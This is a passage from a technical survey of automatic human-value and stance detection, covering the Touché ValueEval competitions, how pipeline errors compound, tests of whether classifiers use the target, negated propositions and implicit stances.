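Only one team in 2024 relied on prompting a large language model. Mishra and Morren (2024), in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one-line descriptions of the 19 values and asked it to name at most one value per sentence. It scored 0.25 on detection, about the same as the organisers' simple trained baseline (0.24).

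The team had expected better results because its models had done well on smaller validation sets, in which about half the sentences referred to the value in question. According to Mishra and Morren's conference slides, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 0.70 on those sets but only 0.18 on the full test set. Mishra and Morren leave the difference as an open question.

Rarity alone could account for most of the drop in F1. Suppose a detector finds 62% of the sentences that refer to a value and wrongly flags 15% of the others. If half the sentences refer to the value, its F1 is 0.70. If only 3% do, the average for a value in this corpus, the same detector's F1 is 0.19, because false alarms outnumber correct detections by almost eight to one. F1 is likely to drop in this way whenever a pipeline validated on a balanced sample is run on ordinary text.

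### What the direction score leaves out

Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the competition's web page, gives the scoring rules. For each sentence and value, a program submits its confidence that the sentence attains the value and its confidence that the sentence constrains it. If the two add up to at least 0.5, the program counts as having found the value. For direction, the scorer considers only the values that are present according to the gold labels, and takes the direction with the higher confidence as the program's answer.

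Suppose a sentence constrains the value of face, and a program submits 0.1 for "attained" and 0.2 for "constrained". The total is only 0.3, so the program has missed the value, but it still gets credit for the right direction. False alarms don't affect the direction score either. The 0.83 therefore measures how well a program judges direction once people have found the value, not how accurate the whole pipeline is.

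Random guessing is also too low a baseline. Touché told teams that wanted to enter only the detection part to submit zero for "constrained" throughout, which amounts to calling every value attained. The leaderboard still gives these entries a direction score. It lists Mishra and Morren's GPT-4o entry at 0.70, but they did not attempt direction, so the score does not measure how well GPT-4o judges it. Several entries that Legkas and colleagues trained without direction labels appear at 0.68 or 0.69. A program can evidently score about 0.70 without judging direction, so that is a more sensible floor than 0.52. The organisers' simple baseline, which did learn direction, scored 0.81.

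Yunis (2024), in *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, reached the top score of 0.83 with a classifier that is not given the value it is judging. It assigns one label, "attained" or "constrained", to the whole sentence. The sentence "The curfew will keep the streets safe but stop people going where they like" attains security and constrains freedom of action, so the classifier must get one of them wrong. Such sentences are uncommon in the competition data, so ignoring the value causes few errors there. It would cause more in a corpus of debates about trade-offs.

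### How errors compound

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 sentences refer to a value. The detector finds 60% of those 50 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 950. The direction classifier is then right for 83% of the sentences the detector correctly found (this treats the F1 of 0.83 as an accuracy).

| Outcome | Sentences (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Value present, found, direction right | 25 |
| Value present, found, direction wrong | 5 |
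| Value present, missed | 20 |
| Value absent, flagged anyway | 28 |
| Value absent, not flagged | 922 |

The pipeline flags about 58 sentences and gets both the value and the direction right in about 25 of them, or 43%. Those 25 are only half of the sentences that actually refer to the value. Plain accuracy would again be misleading, because the pipeline handles 947 sentences correctly and a program that never flagged anything would handle 950.

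These rates are also optimistic. The example detector has an F1 of 0.55, while the 2024 winner scored 0.49 on power–resources, a value that also appears in 5% of sentences. For a rarer value, the results are much worse. If only 10 of the 1,000 sentences referred to it and the rates stayed the same, the pipeline would flag about 36 sentences and get both the value and the direction right in about 5 of them.

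*Philo of Alexandria at Touché* (Yeste, Coll-Ardanuy and Rosso, 2024) describes one team's entry, a two-step system of this kind. One model finds the values, and a second decides whether the sentence attains or constrains each of them. The system scored 0.28 on detection and 0.82 on direction. The organisers calculated the two scores independently, so the scores don't show how often the system got both the value and the direction right.

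Adding more filters doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tried asking first whether a sentence expresses any value, then which broad group the value belongs to, and then which value it is. For one pair of broad groups, F1 stayed at 0.58 on the full test set with the first filter, even though it had risen from 0.58 to 0.77 on the validation data when they scored only the sentences that passed the filter.

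As with the direction score, the higher figure is higher because it leaves out the earlier step's mistakes. A filter can remove false alarms, but later steps cannot recover a sentence it discards. If three steps each keep 80% of the sentences they should, and their mistakes are independent, only about 51% of those sentences get through all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Yeste and Rosso found that a model predicting the 19 values directly usually did at least as well as the filtered versions. Combining several models and adjusting the confidence needed for each label improved results more reliably than filtering.

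### Attained is not the same as supported

Even a perfect score on direction in ValueEval wouldn't fully show that a system can judge stance, because the labels don't quite describe stance. Touché defines an attained value as one the text mentions as something that "is or should be attained", and a constrained value as one the text describes as thwarted or not attained. The "attained" label therefore covers texts that only report that a value is attained, without saying that it should be.

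Yunis quotes two sentences about justice from the dataset. In the first, relatives of people killed in the Northern Ireland conflict meet to mourn and to campaign for justice, and the gold label is "attained". In the second, a speaker had hoped for justice for dead family members and says that it "hasn't happened", and the gold label is "constrained". The second speaker plainly wants justice, but a pipeline that treated "constrained" as "opposed" would count this person as opposing it.

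As with ValuePrism's descriptions of actions, the author's attitude to the event is missing. For free speech, the combinations are:

| Event | The author welcomes it | The author regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| A court lifts a ban on a newspaper (value attained) | Supports free speech | Opposes free speech |
| A court bans a newspaper (value constrained) | Opposes free speech | Supports free speech |

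The labels match only in the left-hand column. A newspaper that campaigns against censorship will publish many stories about bans and arrests, so its articles would get many "constrained" labels and could look hostile to free speech. The same problem arises with manifestos, since one party's manifesto could easily contain both "We will restore the right to protest" and "This government has gutted the right to protest." ValueEval's labels don't record the author's attitude, so we can't tell from them how often that attitude differs from the label.

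These labels suit a study of whether the press portrays a value as flourishing or under threat, but a researcher who wants to claim that a corpus supports a value needs a different label.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses labels that are closer to stance. GPT-4.1-mini first identifies the Schwartz values in a text, and GPT-4.1 then classifies the text as endorsing acting on each value, discouraging it, or discussing it neutrally. On 240 examples, the system's agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Two people labelling both the presence of a value and the stance reached 0.81, so the system was well short of human consistency, though the sample is small.

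### What the 2026 studies add

Researchers have since tried several ways to improve detection on the 2024 data. The most systematic comparison is *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), which varied the surrounding text, the size of the model and the information it received about values. The study compared two versions of DeBERTa, trained on about 45,000 labelled sentences, with three much larger language models given only instructions and definitions.

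Full documents helped the trained models. Macro-F1 for the smaller DeBERTa rose from 0.260 with the sentence alone to 0.285 with the full document. The larger DeBERTa gained slightly more, but got worse when given only two sentences on either side. Full documents did not help the prompted models, and Qwen2.5 72B's score dropped from 0.215 to 0.171. Documents contain a lot of irrelevant material, and a model probably needs training to learn which parts matter for the sentence it is labeling.

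Explanations of the values helped more consistently. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short passages containing definitions, advice for annotators and contrasts between similar values, and gave each model the two passages closest to its input. This raised every model's score in every setting, by 0.013 to 0.030. When they repeated the test with randomly chosen passages, the smaller DeBERTa kept nearly all of its gain, so most of that gain came from training on the theory's vocabulary. Gemma 3 12B, the only prompted model in this test, gained little or nothing unless the passages were relevant.

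The passages could also cause errors. In one article, a minister argued that maintaining living standards requires immigration. DeBERTa first labeled this as care for one's own group, then correctly switched to societal security when given the full document and passages about that value. In the same article, a commissioner said that the handling of irregular arrivals must improve. The gold label was conformity to rules, which the model assigned correctly without the passages, but it wrongly added societal security when given them. The passages had made the model more likely to assign that value throughout the article.

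Training mattered more than model size. The best result, 0.314, came from the smaller DeBERTa with the full document and the passages. The best prompted model scored 0.241, and Mistral's model with 123 billion parameters did no better than Qwen's with 72 billion. DeBERTa learned from the same annotators whose labels it had to predict, so part of its lead may reflect their habits rather than a better grasp of values.

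Using the structure of Schwartz's circle did not help much either. *Beyond Independent Labels* adjusted a classifier's answers by favouring combinations of neighbouring values and penalising combinations of distant ones. This made the sets of labels slightly more consistent with the theory, which a randomly ordered circle did not do, but macro-F1 rose only from 0.293 to 0.294. Describing the circle in a prompt for Qwen2.5 72B made the model assign more values per sentence and slightly lowered its F1, from 0.243 to 0.240.

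None of these studies beat the 2024 winner over all 19 values. They used English translations, on which Legkas and colleagues had already reached 0.37. Yeste and Rosso designed their comparison to isolate causes rather than to get the highest score, so the lack of improvement isn't quite a sign of stagnation. They also describe their results for prompted models as a floor, because they tried neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning. The models they prompted date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

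All three studies also merged "attained" and "constrained" into a single label for the presence of a value, so they didn't test how well direction can be judged. The competition's best score for direction remains 0.83.

### The 2023 winner on the 2024 data

A detector's score also depends heavily on the kind of text. In the 2023 round, 39 teams worked with 9,324 short arguments, each with a conclusion and a premise for or against it. The teams only had to identify which of 20 categories of values each argument drew on. The winning system averaged the predictions of 12 models and scored 0.56. It scored 0.20 when the organisers ran it on the 2024 data without retraining.

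The two rounds set different tasks. The 2023 arguments were written in a form that made the reasoning explicit, and around nine in ten of those in the main dataset drew on more than one category. The 2024 data consists of ordinary sentences from longer texts. Half of these sentences express no value, and the list of values is slightly different. Rarer values would lower the F1 even for an equally good detector.

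The organisers trained their simple baseline afresh each year, so its drop gives a rough idea of how much of the winner's fall comes from the harder task. The baseline fell by 0.18, from 0.42 to 0.24, while the winner fell by 0.36. So perhaps half of the winner's fall reflects the harder task and the other half the lack of retraining. The winner had clearly beaten the baseline in 2023 but did worse than it in 2024.

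The 2023 round showed signs of this, a pattern familiar from argument mining. The same winner scored 0.40 on arguments from an Islamic religious text and 0.27 on arguments from *New York Times* articles about the pandemic. The newspaper set had only 80 arguments, so its score is imprecise, but news is the sort of text that people want to score. Before using an existing detector on a new corpus, a researcher should label a random sample of that corpus and retest the detector on it.

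## Does the judge take account of the target?

Yunis's classifier reached the top direction score in the 2024 value-detection competition without receiving the target value as input. Classifiers that do receive the target may not use it. Researchers can test for this by changing the target and keeping the text the same. The table shows three such changes for an invented sentence, "Nobody should need a permit to march", which supports the target "people should be free to protest".

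| Change | New target | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the target | None | Accuracy should fall over many texts |
| Swap it | "Public transport should be free" | "For" should become "neither" |
| Negate it | "People should not be free to protest" | "For" should become "against" |

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit of models' moral verdicts, calls negation the cleanest available test because it specifies exactly how a model should respond. When a statement is negated, the stance labels "for" and "against" should swap, and "neither" should stay the same. This only works if the new statement is a true negation of the original. Someone can oppose both "all protests should be legal" and "no protests should be legal", so a judge that answers "against" to both may be right.

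### The merger tweets

Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, hid the target from a classifier and found that its performance barely changed. Their main dataset, WT–WT, has 51,284 labelled examples of tweets about five company mergers, four in healthcare and one in entertainment. A tweet is labelled "support" if it suggests that the merger will go through, "refute" if it suggests that it won't, and otherwise "comment" or "unrelated". A headline calling the Aetna–Humana deal probable and the Anthem–Cigna deal unlikely supports the first and refutes the second.

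The team trained two versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One version received the tweet and the target, and the other received only the tweet. In the healthcare tests, each version learned from tweets about three mergers and then labelled tweets about the fourth. Both averaged a macro-F1 of 0.72, close to the 0.74 that the dataset's creators gave as the upper bound for human experts. On two of the four mergers, the version without the target slightly exceeded the human figure.

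Other Twitter datasets gave similar results.

| Dataset | Macro-F1, target hidden | Macro-F1, target shown | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT–WT, healthcare mergers | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| WT–WT, entertainment merger | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| SemEval-2016 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Pairs of politicians | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| RumourEval 2017 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| RumourEval 2019 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
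| Encryption debate | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

The main reason is that hardly any text in these datasets appears with more than one target. In WT–WT, only 2% of tweets have labels for different targets, and most of the other datasets have no such texts. A program can therefore learn to label the tweets without using the target. Certain words helped it do so, such as "block", which appeared in 22% of the tweets that refuted a healthcare merger. The target did help when the classifier had trained only on healthcare deals and was tested on the entertainment merger, where many of the familiar words were probably missing.

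Kaushal and colleagues then built a new dataset, tWT–WT, in which the same tweet takes different labels. They added examples in three steps:

1. They gave every merger an opposite, a negated target. If a tweet supported the merger, they added a copy that refuted the negated target, and vice versa.
2. If a tweet had a label for only one merger, and that label wasn't "unrelated", they paired it with a different merger and labelled the new pair "unrelated".
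3. They copied half of the "comment" examples and three quarters of the "unrelated" ones, replaced the target with its negation and kept the label.

A tweet about discord between Anthem and Cigna, for example, refutes their merger, supports its negation, and is unrelated to the merger of CVS and Aetna. The finished dataset has 111,596 tweet-target pairs.

On this dataset, BERT averaged 0.26 without the target, barely above random guessing (0.22), and 0.51 with it. The low score without the target was almost inevitable, because a program that can't see the target has to give every copy of a tweet the same label. The 0.51 shows that BERT could learn to use the target when the training data required it, but was much worse at this than its 0.72 on the original data suggested. The comparison between 0.51 and 0.72 is rough, because the two datasets contain the labels in different proportions.

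The negated targets are artificial. People tweet about a merger, not about its negation, and the new labels come from a rule rather than from annotators. A model might struggle with an odd target such as "the merger of CVS and Aetna will not happen" and still handle the targets people normally write. The swapped targets may be too easy, because a program can often spot an unrelated merger by checking for the company names. WT–WT also records forecasts rather than approval, so its task is quite different from judging whether a text supports a value.

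Garg and Caragea (2024), in *Stanceformer*, later found the same weakness in the 2016 competition data. Hiding the target lowered BERT's score by only 1.2 points, to 60.1, and lowered the score of BERTweet, a version trained on tweets, by only 1.6 points, to 62.6. Increasing the models' attention to the target raised their original scores by 1.1 and 1.8 points.

Even when the target is hidden, however, a classifier can often infer it from the tweet. Garg and Caragea used four of the competition's targets, and a tweet praising God is much more likely to be about atheism than about Hillary Clinton. The classifier can therefore learn that praise of God means "against". This is harmless while the target is "atheism", but it gives the wrong answer if a researcher changes the target to "religion".

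### Replies that need no target

Li and Scarton (2023) offered a more charitable explanation of such results in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* They studied replies to tweets that had started a rumour. Each reply supports the rumour, denies it, asks for evidence, or merely comments. Some replies have a clear stance even without the original tweet, such as "Fake news", which is a denial whatever the rumour was.

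To count such replies, two annotators read replies without the original tweets, judged whether they needed the original to infer the stance, and guessed the stance. If the guess didn't match the gold label, Li and Scarton counted the reply as target-dependent after all. In the validation set, 51% of denials and 29% of supporting replies were target-independent, compared with 72% and 13% in the test set. No comment in the samples was target-independent. The annotators agreed on 72.5% of replies (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57), so the distinction isn't always clear.

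Much of the success of a classifier that reads only the reply comes from denials that can be recognized without the target. It scored 0.89 on those and 0.21 on denials that do need the target, measured by F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. Li and Scarton conclude that much of the apparent shortcut is a real property of the texts, since people can also read the first group of denials correctly without the target.

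Li and Scarton found that target-aware models also did poorly. A version of BERTweet that received both the original tweet and the reply scored only 0.17 on the target-dependent denials. Three systems built to read the whole conversation did not correctly identify any target-dependent support or denial that the reply-only classifier had missed. They then replaced the original tweet with a blank, or with a tweet about a different rumour, and counted how many of BERTweet's predictions stayed the same.

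| BERTweet's prediction, for replies that need the target | Unchanged with a blank | Unchanged with another rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 69.9% | 82.9% |
| Support | 40.3% | 54.1% |

So the classifier mostly ignored the target when it predicted a denial, even for replies that people could not interpret without it. It used the target more when it predicted support.

The defence of target-independent replies applies only partly to values. "This is false" counts as a denial because the target is always the post that the reply answers. When a researcher scores whether replies support or oppose free speech, the target is free speech instead of the post. "This is false" leans towards free speech under a post praising censorship and against it under a post attacking censorship, so a judge that sees only the reply cannot know which way it leans.

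### Attacking the opposite of a value

If the judge does need the target, it has to connect the target with whatever the text talks about. Bar-Haim, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017), in *Stance Classification of Context-Dependent Claims*, broke this into steps. Their program receives a debate topic and a claim, and decides whether the claim supports the topic. It first finds the claim's own target, the phrase about which the claim says something good or bad. It then determines the claim's sentiment towards that phrase, and finally whether the phrase is consistent with the topic's target or contrasts with it. The stance is the product of three numbers, each +1 or −1:

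Stance = claim's sentiment × relation between the targets × topic's sentiment

The topic "This house would ban boxing" has a sentiment of −1 towards boxing. The claim that boxing is among the deadliest sports also has a sentiment of −1, and its target is the same, which gives a factor of +1. The stance is (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1, so the claim supports the ban.

The method suits values because people often defend a value by attacking its opposite. Bar-Haim and colleagues give the example of supporting freedom of speech by criticising censorship. For the invented claims below, the value proposition is "people should be free to speak their minds", so the topic's sentiment is +1.

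| Claim | Its target | Sentiment | Relation to free speech | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open debate exposes bad ideas" | Open debate | +1 | +1 | For |
| "Censorship protects the powerful" | Censorship | −1 | −1 | For |
| "Censorship keeps children safe" | Censorship | +1 | −1 | Against |
| "Free speech gives cover to bullies" | Free speech | −1 | +1 | Against |

A program that looks only at sentiment gets both censorship claims backwards. Such claims are common. Bar-Haim and colleagues had five annotators label each of 2,394 claims from Wikipedia articles on 55 debate topics. The scheme fitted 94.4% of the claims, and for those claims, the formula reproduced the separately collected labels 99.6% of the time. The claim's target contrasted with the topic's in 20% of those claims.

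In one published example of a claim that doesn't fit, the topic was a ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the claim was that parents, rather than bureaucrats, should decide what is appropriate for their children. This appeal to a right opposes the ban without praising or criticising anything that matches or contrasts with selling games. Claims that didn't fit made up 5.6% of the total, but arguments like this, which set one value against another, may well be more common than that in texts about values.

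People can also disagree about how two targets are related. The dataset treats national unity as the opposite of multiculturalism, so it counts praise of national unity as opposition to multiculturalism, and many supporters of multiculturalism would object. Similarly, a judge that treats hate speech laws as the opposite of free speech relies on a disputed view, since some people think these laws let minorities speak without fear. Censorship is an easier case because restricting speech is part of what the word means.

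People could apply the scheme almost perfectly, but the 2017 program could not. To detect contrasts, it searched web queries and Wikipedia headings for pairs of phrases joined by words such as "vs" rather than "and". Over the whole test set, this method was no more accurate than assuming that the targets never contrast, which is right 79.6% of the time. The full system was 63.2% accurate on all claims, but 83.6% accurate on the 30% where its confidence was highest.

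*Finding Common Ground* (2025) reports that every language model it tested did exceptionally well on this dataset, and calls this surprising because small Llama 2 models had done poorly in earlier evaluations. Some of the improvement may come from memorized labels, which were public long before these models were trained. But a model that always overlooked contrasting targets would get about a fifth of the claims wrong, so current models must be handling many of these targets correctly.

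### Large language models and negated targets

Unlike the classifiers of 2021, prompted models were not trained on the dataset's own pairs of tweets and labels, so they have had less chance to learn that a particular word goes with a particular label. Li and Scarton found an early sign of this difference when they prompted a chat model based on Meta's first LLaMA, with and without the original tweet. Hiding the original tweet lowered the chat model's overall score from 0.42 to 0.26, while the trained BERTweet scored slightly higher without it (0.48) than with it (0.44).

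Recent models rarely mistake support for opposition. In the test on Chinese conversations by Li and colleagues, the models had reasoning modes off and no labelled examples in the prompt. GPT-5.6 confused "favor" with "against" in only 35 of 2,584 answers, and nearly all of its errors involved "neutral". Claude Sonnet 5 confused the two sides 101 times. Jev, a cheaper model designed to choose among fixed options, did so 373 times, so the dataset gives models many chances to make this error. A model that ignored the target would probably have made it far more than 35 times.

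The form of the target still matters. The same test used both noun phrases and full claims as targets, and all five prompted models did worse on claims. GPT-5.6's macro-F1 was 78.0 for noun phrases and 70.7 for claims, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 76.2 and 70.1. The weakest model, Qwen3.8-Flash, fell from 60.8 to 48.6. Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they often contain negations or conditions. The two kinds of target came with different texts, which may explain some of the gap. The gap is still a concern for scoring values, because a value proposition is a full claim.

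Other tests confirm that models handle negation poorly, though they don't measure stance detection directly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) inserted words such as "not" and "never" into questions that models had answered correctly. This should make the old answer wrong, but the models changed it in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. They were less likely to change an answer when they had been confident in the original. A judge that made the same error would label a text "for" both a value proposition and its negation.

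Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, got milder results with 239 policy statements. They asked four open models how far they agreed with each statement, then asked again after negating it or replacing a key word with its opposite. A model that agrees that event organisers should be able to ask for vaccination certificates, for example, should disagree with the negated version. The researchers also reworded the statements in ways that kept the meaning, such as switching to the passive.

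The share of answers that pointed the wrong way after a rewrite ranged from 0% to 27%, depending on the model and the type of rewrite. The larger model in each family made fewer such errors, at most 19% for Gemma 3 12B and 14.3% for Qwen3 14B. These figures cover only pairs in which the model took a clear side both times, which the larger models often did not do. The figures also describe the models' own opinions. A model may agree with both versions of a statement because it tends to agree with whatever it reads, and this tendency does not necessarily affect how it interprets somebody else's text.

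The 2021 finding therefore holds for small classifiers trained on data with one target per text, as Garg and Caragea's results confirm. It doesn't transfer well to strong prompted models, which seem to use the target but have more difficulty when the target is a long or negated claim. The conclusion about prompted models is less certain, because none of these 2026 studies gave a strong model the same texts with the target negated and compared the stance labels. *Targeted-WTWT* (2021), the web page for Kaushal and colleagues' dataset, still listed only their four original baselines in September 2025. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that DeepSeek-V4 scored between 81 and 83 on the original WT–WT without training on it, but a high score on that dataset doesn't show that a model uses the target.

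### Rewording a value proposition

Rewording a proposition can change its meaning and therefore the label. For example, the invented post "Platforms should delete medical lies, but nobody should go to prison for posting them" supports a proposition that platforms should remove medical lies, but opposes one that people should be jailed for posting them.

| Value proposition | Correct label |
|---|---|
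| "The state should not imprison people for what they say" | For |
| "The state should imprison people for what they say" | Against |
| "Platforms should publish whatever users write" | Against |
| "People should be free to speak their minds" | Depends on whether deletion limits that freedom |
| "Censorship is wrong" | Depends on whether deletion is censorship |

All five propositions could appear in a study of free speech. Even if every label were correct, a corpus full of such posts would look strongly in favour of free speech under the first proposition and strongly opposed under the third. The researcher therefore has to choose a wording that fits the study's claim.

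Labels can also change when the meaning stays nearly the same. Liu, Chieu and Chen (2023), in *Multi-label and Multi-target Sampling of Machine Annotation for Computational Stance Detection*, took the 2016 tweets on atheism and replaced the target with "no belief in gods", "religion" or "believe in god". For the last two, they reversed the gold labels. GPT-3.5 and two smaller models scored differently on each of the four wordings, and did much better with "religion" than with "atheism". The reversal is imperfect because a believer can dislike organised religion, but that would tend to lower the scores for "religion".

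The tweets' vocabulary may explain the result. People who oppose atheism tend to write about God and seldom mention atheism. In Garg and Caragea's tests, GPT-3.5 scored 24.9 on atheism and 69.4 on the feminist movement, and it labelled "Remember, #God has it all worked out" as taking no position. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) reports a related pattern in newer models. It rates examples on seven sources of difficulty, including whether the text names the target. On the most difficult tweets, GPT-4o-mini answered "none" 75% of the time, and the larger GPT-4o also shifted towards "none". An abstractly worded proposition may therefore produce more "neither" labels than one that uses the corpus's own words.

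Labels also vary with the instructions around the proposition. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels could change significantly between prompts with the same meaning, especially in tasks that require interpretation, and that taking a majority vote over several prompts only partly stabilised them. Stating both sides of an issue in the prompt may help. The best prompt that Röttger and colleagues tried for their judge describes both the positive and the negative position, so the model doesn't have to infer what opposing the issue would mean.

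Training on several targets per text can also help. Liu and colleagues had a language model label the 2016 tweets, then added about 1,200 examples in which a phrase from the same tweet had the opposite label from the original target. A small classifier trained on the expanded set scored 0.63 on VAST, where most topics were new to it, compared with 0.39 without the extra targets. Training on the human labels for the original tweets gave 0.41.

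A researcher can check a prompted judge without gold labels by running it twice on the same texts, once with the value proposition and once with its true negation. If a text gets "for" both times, at least one of the labels is wrong. If 30 of 200 texts get incompatible labels, at least 30 of the 400 labels are wrong, so the average error rate over the two runs is at least 7.5%. The real rate could be much higher, because the judge can also give a text compatible labels that are both wrong.

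The two runs can also show whether the judge tends to agree with any proposition. The score for each run is the share of texts labelled "for" minus the share labelled "against". An unbiased judge would give the proposition and its negation scores of equal size and opposite sign. Suppose the scores are instead +0.50 for the proposition and −0.20 for its negation. If the judge leans towards "for" by the same amount in both runs, the lean is (0.50 − 0.20)/2 = 0.15 and the corrected score for the proposition is (0.50 + 0.20)/2 = 0.35.

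## Implied, sarcastic and quoted stances

Even a judge that takes account of the target has to work out how the text relates to it, and many texts don't state this directly. The author may never mention the target, may mean the opposite of the literal words, or may be repeating someone else. Small trained models make many mistakes on all three kinds of text. There is much less evidence on current large language models, although Pangtey and colleagues still list implicit stance as an open challenge.

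### A tweet about God

The tweet "Remember, #God has it all worked out" comes from the 2016 competition. Its target is atheism, and its gold label is "against". Garg and Caragea report that BERTweet labelled it "favor" and GPT-3.5 "none". To reach the gold label, a judge has to supply at least five premises:

1. The author is sincere and isn't mocking people who talk this way.
2. A God who has worked everything out must exist, so the author believes in God.
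3. Atheism is the rejection of belief in any god.
4. The author therefore disagrees with atheism.
5. Disagreeing with atheism counts as being against it.

The middle three premises are fairly safe. The premise about sincerity depends on who is speaking, and the last one depends on what "atheism" means. If it means the proposition "there is no god", the author is against it. If it means "people should be free to live without religion", the tweet doesn't indicate the author's stance, and GPT-3.5's answer is right.

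*Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes the task as choosing the most probable stance. Its example is a tweet hostile to Mitt Romney, whose writer probably favours his opponent Barack Obama, though a person can dislike both. The most probable stance depends on where the text comes from. Most of the competition's tweets on atheism are labelled "against", so guessing that a pious tweet opposes atheism is usually right. The same guess would be much less reliable for pious language in condolence cards.

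Garg and Caragea read all 165 atheism tweets that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Some of these tweets were Bible verses or short sayings that convey no stance by themselves, and annotators had labelled them using background knowledge. The model had answered "none" for 160 of the 220 atheism tweets in the test set, while only 28 have that gold label. The choice of prompt also matters a great deal on this target. Garg and Caragea suspected that 50 of the 165 gold labels were wrong. If GPT-3.5 was right in all 50 cases, its accuracy rises from 25% to 48%, which is still poor. That estimate is generous, because the model's answer may be wrong even where the gold label is doubtful.

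Missing knowledge can also mislead the annotators. *Stance Reasoner* discusses an excited tweet about "a major development" at Urgenda, an environmental organisation. Annotators marked it as neutral on climate change, probably because they hadn't heard of the group. The language model labelled it "favor" in all five runs, and the researchers agreed with the model. They found 88 annotation errors in the dataset by inspecting such disagreements.

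Writing out the steps that a text leaves implied helps a model judge its stance. *Stance Reasoner* gives Meta's LLaMA 65B a few worked examples, in which a premise interprets the tweet and a conclusion gives the author's stance. On the 2016 tweets, adding hand-written reasoning to the same examples raised the average F1 for "favor" and "against" from 58.3 to 68.5. Choosing examples with implicit stances and taking a majority vote over five runs raised it to 72.6. The researchers point out that the written reasoning may not be what produced the label, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the model made the right inference. LLaMA 65B is an old model, and newer ones that reason by default would probably gain less.

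### From what the text mentions to the target

*Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (Liu, Yap and colleagues, 2023) divides the inference into two parts. A reader first finds something the text does mention and the author's stance towards it. The reader then decides whether that stance implies the same stance on the target (+1), the opposite stance (−1) or nothing about the target (0).

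Their example is the tweet "So can unborn children have rights now?" The tweet's author supports unborn children, and the relation between unborn children and abortion is −1, so the label for abortion is "against". For the target "Trump", the relation is 0 and the label is "none". Bar-Haim and colleagues' formula had no zero because every claim in their dataset was relevant to its topic. A pipeline that runs over a whole corpus needs the zero for most texts.

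Machine-made labels for extra targets helped a small classifier in the experiment described earlier, and human-made labels help too. Liu and colleagues had annotators add 1,500 labels to the 2016 training tweets, each for a phrase whose label differed from the original target's. This raised a small classifier's macro-F1 on tweets about COVID-19 from 0.36 to 0.56, about halfway to the 0.75 scored by a classifier trained directly on COVID-19 tweets.

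In ordinary use, nobody tells the program which target a text is about. Li, Garg and Caragea (2023), in *A New Direction in Stance Detection*, built a system that identifies the target on its own. For a tweet that begins "Jesus, you are my helper", the system generates the phrase "Christianity" and picks the most similar target on a fixed list, which is atheism. Similarity means that the words occur in similar contexts. It shows that Christianity and atheism are related but not that they conflict, so the stance classifier has to determine that the tweet opposes atheism. Pipelines that search a corpus for passages similar to a statement about a value have the same problem, because a passage praising censorship is also similar to a statement about free speech.

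### Arguments from consequences

Many arguments support a policy by pointing to its effects and never name the value at stake. Kobbe, Hulpuş and Stuckenschmidt (2020) study this form of argument in *Unsupervised Stance Detection for Arguments from Consequences*. When fully stated, its premise is that doing A will have good (or bad) consequences, and its conclusion is that people should (or shouldn't) do A. Speakers usually state only the consequence, leaving out the conclusion and the judgment that the consequence is good or bad.

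One of their examples is "Holocaust denial psychologically harms Holocaust survivors", which has the label "in favor" for the topic "Criminalization of Holocaust denial". The unstated premises include the following:

1. Survivors deserve protection from psychological harm. This is the value the argument serves.
2. Making denial a crime would reduce it.
3. Less denial would mean less harm to survivors.
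4. This benefit outweighs the costs of the law, including any cost to free speech.
5. The author is arguing for the law and not merely describing a harm.

To label the same sentence as "against" the value "people should be free to speak their minds", a judge must also assume that such a law limits this freedom, though the sentence doesn't mention speech or law. When the judge sees only the sentence, "neither" is probably a better label, since a person can describe the harm and still oppose a ban.

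When an argument states no claim, Wojatzki et al. propose in *Stance based argument mining* to treat the author's overall stance in the debate as its claim. This works when the text comes from a known debate, as Kobbe and colleagues' claims do. In a general corpus, the researcher would have to guess which debate the author had in mind, if any.

Kobbe and colleagues' program needs no stance-labelled training data. It uses grammatical rules to find three things in a claim and gives each a sign:

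- the direction, which is +1 if the claim is about promoting the target and −1 if it is about reducing it;
- the effect on some object, which is +1 for verbs like "increase" and −1 for verbs like "harm";
- the object's sentiment, which is +1 for good things and −1 for bad ones.

Lists of words supply the signs, and a negation such as "not" reverses them. The program then multiplies:

Claim's stance towards its target = direction × effect × object's sentiment

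In the last step, as in Bar-Haim and colleagues' formula, the program multiplies the result by the topic's stance and by the relation between the two targets.

| | "Legalizing medical marijuana does not increase use and abuse" | "Holocaust denial psychologically harms Holocaust survivors" |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Medical marijuana dispensaries | Criminalization of Holocaust denial |
| Direction | Legalizing: +1 | Denial itself: +1 |
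| Effect | Does not increase: −1 | Harms: −1 |
| Object | Abuse: −1 | Survivors: +1 |
| Claim's stance towards target | +1 | −1 |
| Topic's stance towards target | +1 | −1 |
| Relation between targets | +1 | +1 |
| Result | For | For |

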